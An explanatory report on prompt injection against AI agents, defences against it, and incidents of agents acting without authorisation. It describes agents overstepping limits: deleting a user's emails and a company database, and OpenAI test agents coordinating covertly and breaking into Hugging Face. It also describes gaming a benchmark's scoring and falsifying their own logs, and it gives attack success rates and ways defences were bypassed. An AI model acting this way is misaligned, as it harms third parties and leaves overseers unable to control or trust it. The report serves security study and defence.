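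Attacks also succeeded more often against agents that used specialised tools, such as those for finance or health care (4.8% of attempts), than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or coding agents (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which came from real sessions, may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, attacks on coding agents could succeed more than 2.5% of the time in unfamiliar settings.

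Attacks that beat the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked on the others too. When the researchers reran a sample, these attacks succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's therefore can't assume that an attack will fool only one of them.

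### Newer models and incompatible tests

Newer models do better on the same tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. These figures come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, although Gray Swan designed the benchmark.

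OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement on an internal test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. OpenAI generated the test attacks with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also trains its models against attacks of this kind, so Astra may be less resistant to attackers who use other methods.

Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for the three GPT-5.6 models, which can be compared with the figures that Schneier on Security quotes.

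| Model | OpenAI's test, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's test and the least in Gray Swan's. The difference in the number of attempts could explain why the second column is higher, but it can't easily explain the reversed order. A buyer who saw only one column could choose the wrong model. Developers also differ in how much they publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had reported results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one, and Google for none with its Gemini 3 models.

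### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs compared two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with and without their automated reviewers. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of confidential data.

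| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | None of 720 |
| The latest Claude models without a reviewer | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer | 19.03% |

The Claude result is good, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the upper end of a 95% interval for the true success rate would be about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios, and if repeats of a scenario nearly always ended the same way, the upper end would be closer to 4%.

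We also can't learn much about auto mode from the test, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. OpenAI's reviewer had far more attacks to catch, and it cut the success rate by about 69%. This suggests that a reviewer helps most when the underlying model is less able to resist attacks, though a comparison of two products can't establish that.

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models in the results. This could have made the test harder for other Claude models, if models from one developer share weaknesses, or easier, if Anthropic had trained its newer models to resist whatever fooled the older one. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the extra protection in the companies' own browser tools. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published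 the results.

### Why a small success rate matters

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attacker with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. If the rate is 0.2%, the chance is about 10%.

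Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks and models resist every version of an attack. Schneier on Security quotes figures that show how much difference this makes.

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The difference can be much larger over a longer series of attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would have passed 78% by the eighth attempt. In the test, it reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The formula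 therefore gives a rough upper estimate for repeated attempts on one target, unless the attacker learns from each failure.

When an attacker targets many people's agents, the average number hijacked is the same whether or not the agents fail independently. If 10,000 agents each read one malicious email and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, the attacker hijacks 20 on average. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which agents will follow them.

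### Making attacks fail

Developers try to stop injection by training models to ignore it, filtering what agents read and checking agents' actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, one system scans tool results for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the results reach the model. Anthropic also designed the classifier that reviews the agent's actions never to approve certain ones, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

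Outside testing can make such a reviewer stronger. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic improved the classifier using the ones it missed. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

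Filters and reviewers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless work. Attackers can also study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, succeeding more than 90% of the time against most of them. Jha and colleagues found that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement and address one threat at a time.

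Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, thinks it is impossible to prevent injection completely in the general case. One reader replied on his blog that the difficulty may apply only to models that take in a single stream of text, and that other designs seem possible. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Anthropic's browser agent in 129 test scenarios, but also that OpenAI accepted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if Schneier is wrong about future designs, organisations using agents today need a plan for when an attack succeeds.

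### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. On the refund desk, a lower limit per claim reduces the possible loss from an attack, as it does for ordinary mistakes. If the payment system also sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and never more than the order's price, the attacker can't direct the money to a new account. These limits work even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

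Permissions have to cover everything the agent can reach. An attacker who can't take money may still be able to copy customers' addresses. A shop could let its refund agent open only the order a customer is complaining about, but then the agent couldn't detect that the same customer had claimed for five broken kettles that month. Someone also has to keep the permissions up to date, which is fairly easy for a refund agent and much harder for a general assistant, whose next task nobody knows in advance.

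Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use what they steal. Many programs log in with a key that works for months, so a thief can keep using it long after the break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends using credentials that expire when a job ends and checking identity and permission again for each request. If the refund agent receives a key that works for only one order and expires after ten minutes, someone who copies it can do little with it the next day. But an attacker who controls the agent during those ten minutes can still use the key. The shop also has to run a system that issues the keys, and refunds stop whenever that system fails.

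Isolation separates an agent from other systems. For example, a company can run a coding agent in a sealed copy of a project, with no live customer data and no general internet access. The agencies also recommend putting high-risk agents in separate environments, and preventing agents from writing to their own logs so that a hijacked one can't erase the evidence. Isolation also helps when an agent intrudes on other systems without an outside attacker. But an isolated agent can't download a new package or check a live service, and each exception the company makes for convenience could let the agent reach other systems.

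### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is a simple test for which combinations of abilities are too risky. The three abilities it covers are processing untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of them unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

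The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' complaints, opens order records and sends money. The shop could remove any one of them, but each option has a drawback. It could replace free-text complaints and photos with a form that has fixed options, but some customers' problems wouldn't fit. It could cut off access to order records, but then the agent couldn't confirm what anyone had bought. Or it could have the agent draft refunds for a clerk to send, but that would bring back the cost and weaknesses of human review.

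An agent with only two of the abilities can still do harm. One that reads strangers' messages and writes posts for the shop's public page could publish an attacker's text without seeing any private data. The shop also has to know which abilities its agent actually has. In EchoLeak, Copilot could already read outside emails and private files, and an automatic web request let it send information out.

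A stricter approach is to prevent untrusted text from influencing which actions an agent takes. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich describe CaMeL, a system that divides the work between two models. On the refund desk, it might work like this:

1. The first model receives the shop's instructions but not the complaint. It writes a short program that looks up the order, finds out which item is damaged and refunds that item's listed price.
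2. The second model reads the complaint and the photo. It has no tools, and can only supply the name of the damaged item.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each action, the software applies rules that people have written, such as one that allows refunds only to the original card.

A hidden instruction in the complaint could make the second model name the wrong item, so the shop might refund a coffee machine instead of a kettle. It couldn't add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger, because the model that writes the steps never receives the complaint. An attacker can still lie about the facts, as a dishonest customer can lie to a human clerk.

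This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL suits jobs where the steps are known in advance, but is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps.

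Microsoft's FIDES also relies on rules outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as information-flow control, which tracks where information comes from and restricts where it can go. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind because the same attacks worked on so many models. A company that uses these designs doesn't have to predict how an attacker will word an instruction.

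An organisation using an agent still has to get the rules right. An attacker can do damage without breaking any rules if they are too loose, but overly strict rules make the agent keep stopping to ask for permission, and approval fatigue returns. The organisation in the agencies' example gave its purchasing agent broad access to save time, and could easily write loose rules for the same reason.

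## What have agents done that nobody authorised?

Agents have deleted their users' data and, during tests, broken into other companies' systems without any attacker steering them. In the largest known case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Cases from ordinary use are smaller, and their causes are easier to trace.

### Deleted emails and a deleted database

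In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director and AI researcher at Meta, connected an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source platform, to her main email inbox. She had told it to wait for her permission. According to TechBriefly (2026), the inbox contained so much text that the software summarised the earlier conversation to make room. The summary left out Yue's instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Screenshots show her typing "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time it replied that it had "violated" her instructions.

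This is the weakness in summaries that Li and colleagues describe. Yue was on the loop, but her messages did not stop the agent in time. The agent then saved a rule against changing emails in bulk without approval, but that rule is only text, which the model may not follow. An email account that refused bulk deletions would be safer, though less useful to someone who wants an agent to clear out an inbox.

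In an Australian case reported in August 2026, an agent booking a place at a gym removed another customer from the waiting list. People who ask for a place in a class rarely think to add that others in the queue should keep theirs, and a human assistant would not need to be told. The booking system also failed to stop one customer's software from changing another customer's entry.

The damage was much greater at PocketOS, which makes rental management software. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the company's entire live database and all its backups, taking the service down for 30 hours. Backups give little protection if the same agent can delete them. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to react.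 An approval prompt would have given someone the chance to refuse, although most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw.

Less dramatic overreach may be more common. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying some of its staff's past work with agents, and gives examples of what the system missed. In one, a model noticed that a computing resource was missing, logged into other machines under its owner's name, and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, a model started a second agent session with approval prompts switched off, though the job didn't require that. OpenAI rated both as low-severity.

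### The attack on Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts of the July attack appeared on 26 August 2026: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions said that any other method would fail. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

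OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which no agent could have retrieved the flag through the flaw in question. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents also reached the public internet, found login details that people had left exposed, and used some of these to get into Hugging Face. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of the server workers that process data for Hugging Face, and downloaded four private collections of code.

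| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training, and in some cases reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | OpenAI staff traced the alert to a test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Caused an outage in the shared service | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, replaced it and resumed testing |
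| 8 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to run in OpenAI's tests | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked its agents to the attack |

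OpenAI learned of its agents' role 12 days after they reached the internet and a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had detected the attack but didn't know who was responsible when it went public, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents' activity inside OpenAI, not their attack on Hugging Face, triggered the alert on 19 July. The two companies might still have made the connection without that alert, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

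Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several of these signs and failed to act on others. The June decision is easier to understand because the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, which gave staff an innocent explanation for the alert. In early July, the managers responsible for incident response also didn't realise how much the agents were communicating.

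### Which safeguards were off?

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

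OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer over some of the attacking agents' records and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another experiment, when OpenAI gave a model the software and instructions from its coding product, the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the original level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. METR did not test the safeguards but thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. The case is better evidence of what can go wrong inside a developer's laboratory than of what customers should expect.

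### Why did the agents do it?

The two reports give different motives. OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, in which the agents looked online for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July, quoting Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

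METR reviewed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning text, and concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. But they had inferred from a research paper about ExploitGym that the program would check how they obtained each flag, so they looked for a way to make theirs appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

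In their reasoning text, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but most joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. METR attributes this to the agents' expectation that the board's research would be useful and to their general tendency to help other agents. An agent that would not have attacked anyone by itself may have joined in after hundreds of messages from agents that were already attacking, though nobody has tested this.

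OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp but had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the machine it was using, changed the time stamp and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

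The problem was worse on tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the difference may simply be because agents that fail to finish keep running and have longer to find the board.

### What the investigators could not establish

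METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Most of the records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. It also made ordinary errors, some of which the investigators didn't catch for a while.

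METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the agents had falsified some entries in their own records, though METR found this only in small tests.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended the runs, so nobody can say whether the agents would have found what they were looking for.

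OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions for the investigation. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had earlier argued that investigators should answer such questions after an incident, and The Decoder reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

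### Other cases from tests

OpenAI is not the only developer whose agents have reached real systems during a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and by September it had disclosed a fourth case. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes all four, which happened because someone had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet:

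- Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company whose name resembled that of its made-up target, where it downloaded data about users and erased records.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read a user's personal information, after its attempts to abort had failed.

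The Opus 4.7 case is closest to a plain accident, since the testers had told the agent to attack a company with nearly the same name. The Opus 4.6 case is odder, because the model apparently tried to stop and couldn't.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August that models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 14% if the runs were independent. According to Hindustan Times, the models tended to use social engineering, which means deceiving people to get access or information. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts don't show which model is more prone to such behaviour unless both had a similar number of runs.

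On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent, after its context was reset, wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, and no harm resulted. OpenAI is not certain of the cause, but thinks the behaviour might come from training models to resist prompt injection, a way for outsiders to hijack an agent.

### What caused these incidents?

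The known cases have five main causes, and several cases have more than one.

| Cause | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | The gym booking | The goal covered the user's place but not the other customers' places |
| Lost instruction | Yue's inbox | A summary removed the instruction to wait |
| Excessive access | PocketOS | One agent could delete both the database and its backups |
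| Reward for the wrong result | The Hugging Face attack | Training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles |
| Faulty test environment | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four cases | Some tasks were impossible, and some tests had a live internet connection |

Hindustan Times suggests that agents misbehave partly because their designers build them to reach goals, not to recognise unstated limits. That explains the gym booking well, but not the Hugging Face attack, where the limits were explicit. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use one method, and discussed at length how to make it look as if they had used it. Clearer instructions would therefore probably have done very little to help Hugging Face, although they would probably have helped the gym's customers.

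Tighter access controls would have helped in nearly every case, whatever the model did. The gym could have locked other customers' entries, and PocketOS could have kept a backup that no agent could reach. Anthropic's tests didn't need a live connection. This supports the six cyber security agencies' view that an agent's privileges largely determine its risk.

The Hugging Face attack complicates that view. OpenAI had tried to restrict its agents' access, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that enforced the restriction. Even a limit enforced outside the agent, such as a bank's cap on refunds, may not hold against an agent that is very good at finding software flaws and has days to look. The risk is remote for most agents now in use, but developers who test their most capable models can't treat a single barrier as secure. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers.

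### What can incident reports establish?

A well-documented incident shows that something can happen, and sometimes why, but not how often. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 cases since 2022. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 340 in a month. The two counts can only differ this much if they use very different rules for what to include.

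Neither count includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, so neither shows how often agents go wrong. Thirty incidents in 30,000 runs would be one in 1,000, a worrying rate for agents that handle refunds, while the same number in 30 million runs would be one in a million. The institute's 122 runs do give a rate, but they were security tests, so the 8% can't be applied to agents that answer email or book gym classes.

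The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's figure was also higher than its previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Agents may have become more likely to misbehave, but more of them were also in use, and people may have reported more cases after the Hugging Face attack made the news. The way reports are classified adds further uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, uses a language model to classify reports that experts and the public submitted to another database.

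Developers decide most of what becomes public about their agents' unauthorised actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may just publish more. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

OpenAI has been slow to disclose some incidents involving its agents. In September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts by its agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost inactive for a decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for future disclosures (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Its first reports under that framework covered six incidents (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses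 six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, 2026). In October it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

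California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the claim that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times in tests and made only 27 of those cases public. The complaint also alleges that agents entered a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has tested these allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem.

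A company that reports its incidents will look worse than one that stays silent, so every company has a reason to say less. METR admits that its report on the Hugging Face attack was affected by concern that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions.

Several of the most serious cases came from tests with protections removed, so they probably overstate the risk from finished products. Tests can also understate it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's 3 December post on how it checks its models, reports that fixed tests cover only known problems and that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work. OpenAI also has AI agents search for bad behaviour in its models, but this doesn't show how often it occurs in practice. OpenAI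 therefore combines both methods with monitoring of real use.

### Early loss of control or ordinary engineering failure?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the Hugging Face attack a significant loss of control. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying that OpenAI also lost "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure to the agents, and that similar events could happen in financial markets. OpenAI confirms that agents gained administrator control of part of its research systems, but it treats this as separate from the attack and says customer data was unaffected.

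Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes a similar view to Russell's. Writing in a personal capacity in *Planned Obsolescence*, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The analyst firm Forrester reads the case as a failure of containment. The models had a goal that rewarded breaking into things, fewer restraints than usual and an unplanned way out, so a security team should have expected trouble. OpenAI's technical report gives a broadly similar explanation, attributing the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though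 his comment concerns the company's conduct rather than the agents'.

The United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By this standard, OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for nearly two weeks. It could still stop them, and began doing so soon after it noticed the activity on 19 July. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, wants safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it, which would address the concerns of both sides.

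The July attack may have been both an engineering failure and an early loss of control, but the two explanations differ more in what they predict. If it was mainly an engineering failure, such incidents should become rare once developers repair their tests, close the gaps and keep safeguards on. If it was an early loss of control, more capable models should keep finding new ways to escape.

The evidence so far is mixed. Two events favour Russell's reading. OpenAI repaired its systems after the outage in early July, but a day after testing resumed, its agents had found another way onto the internet. On 20 September, according to the California complaint as Infobae reports it, an agent escaped again during training, despite two months of stronger controls. But OpenAI's experiments suggest that ordinary product instructions and software can prevent most of this behaviour, which would be surprising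 if the agents were beyond control. OpenAI ran those experiments itself, after the incidents, and an outside group could check them by giving the same models the same tasks with the safeguards on.

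## Can anyone establish what an agent did, and why?

METR's investigators had most of the attacking agents' records and still couldn't explain why so many of the agents stopped at once. Most people with a complaint about an agent have much less evidence. They can usually establish what the agent did if someone kept a good record. Finding out why is harder, because a model's explanation may leave out what influenced its behavior.

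Suppose a customer writes on 12 October that a kettle she ordered on 3 October arrived cracked, and the refund agent wrongly refuses her, saying the order is outside the shop's 30-day limit. Three kinds of evidence could help the shop work out what went wrong.

| Question | Evidence | What it could reveal about the refusal | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer build and test the agent to do? | Documentation | The refund policy, the agent's limits and its error rate in tests | Whether this refusal was an error |
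| What did the agent do? | The action record, a stored log of inputs, tool calls and results | The order lookup returned the date "03/10/2026" and a note about four earlier claims, and the agent never opened the photo | Whether the date, the note or something else led to the refusal |
| Why did it do that? | An explanation, from the model or from experiments | The model may have treated the date as 10 March, as an American reader would | Whether the explanation is true, unless someone tests it |

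### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 facts about each one, such as its price, tools, approval rules and safety tests. They used public sources and a few corrections from developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour.

The researchers found no public information for 17% of all 1,350 entries, but for 56% of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Nine agents had published scores on capability tests. For 25 agents, the developers had disclosed no internal safety test results, and only three agents had documented testing by outsiders. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety topics, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it on one topic.

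The gaps were largest for business platforms, which companies use to build their own agents. Safety information was missing for 66% of their entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The shop would probably use one of these platforms, built on another company's model. The platform's developer can't foresee how the shop will use the agent, and the shop can't inspect the model.

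Many developers rely on documents about the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system card, a document describing the developer's tests and the risks found, though they give the number as two in one passage. A model's system card can't cover an agent's tools, memory and instructions, which also affect how safely the agent behaves.

A developer with a blank entry may have run the test but kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Chinese, and it doesn't cover agents released in 2026.

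Even complete documentation would not explain why the agent refused the customer's claim. If tests showed that the agent refuses 1% of valid claims, the shop still would not know whether this refusal was one of those errors. The shop could, however, use the documentation to decide where to look, for example if it showed that the developer had never tested dates written in different national formats.

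### What a usable record contains

To reconstruct the refusal, the shop would need a record of:

- the exact version of the model, its instructions and its tools
- everything the model received before each step, and where each part came from
- each tool call, with its details, time and result
- the permissions the agent was using, and the name of anyone who approved an action
- a reference number linking each step to the claim and to any other agents involved

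The program around the model should write the log entries, because it runs the tools and receives the results directly. A log written by the model would only be the model's own account of its work.

Recording the version matters because the same agent may not make the same decision twice. Eight of the 35 IBM developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues raised this as a risk. One had replaced a fixed keyword search with an agent that writes its own database queries, which made the product more adaptable but "at a cost of repeatability". If the shop reruns the claim and the agent pays the refund this time, the original record may be the only evidence that the agent first refused it.

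Often no single log covers the whole job. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) notes that the information needed to reconstruct a run can be spread over plans, tool calls, memory and the model's input. Logs can also be long. The paper describes a test of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and four others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. Researchers asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The five agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words.

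The record is also split among companies. On the refund desk, the shop might hold the customer's emails, the platform the tool calls, the model's developer the reasoning text and the bank the payments. These companies may use different reference numbers and delete their records on different dates. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents provided detailed records of actions with visible reasoning, and six gave only summaries of the reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

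A complete record of an agent's actions can fail to reveal an attack. The hijacked purchasing agent's log, for example, showed only actions it had permission to take. An investigator can trace such actions to an attacker only if the log also contains the text the agent read beforehand.

### Identifiers and tamper-evident logs

Identifiers could help investigators connect records held by different companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging their activity. An identifier could include the agent's developer, the organisation responsible for it and the session. If the customer had sent her complaint through an AI assistant with an identifier, the shop would know which company to ask whether the assistant had changed her message.

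Few agents identify themselves reliably. Of the 30 agents in the index, seven published stable details that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with AI. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Developers have some reason to avoid identification, since a website that recognises an agent can block it.

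Anyone can copy a plain name, so a digital signature is a stronger identifier. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that signed its web requests. OpenAI signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which a website can use to check that the request came from ChatGPT Agent. The signature doesn't establish that the user wanted the request, because an agent hijacked by an attacker will still send requests with valid signatures.

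Tamper-evident logs address a different problem, which is that someone may alter a record after an incident. A common method gives every entry a code that depends on all the entries before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1) ‖ x_n)

Here x_n is the nth entry, h_(n−1) is the code of the entry before it, and ‖ joins the two. H is a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code that changes unpredictably when even one character is different. If someone edits entry 40 of 100, its code and the next 60 codes will no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the shop would need to send the latest one to an outside auditor, perhaps every hour.

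This method shows whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when the agent or program wrote it. It also can't show actions that nobody logged. Because agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case, the shop would also want a record that the agent can't write to, such as the bank's list of payments.

### The cost of keeping everything

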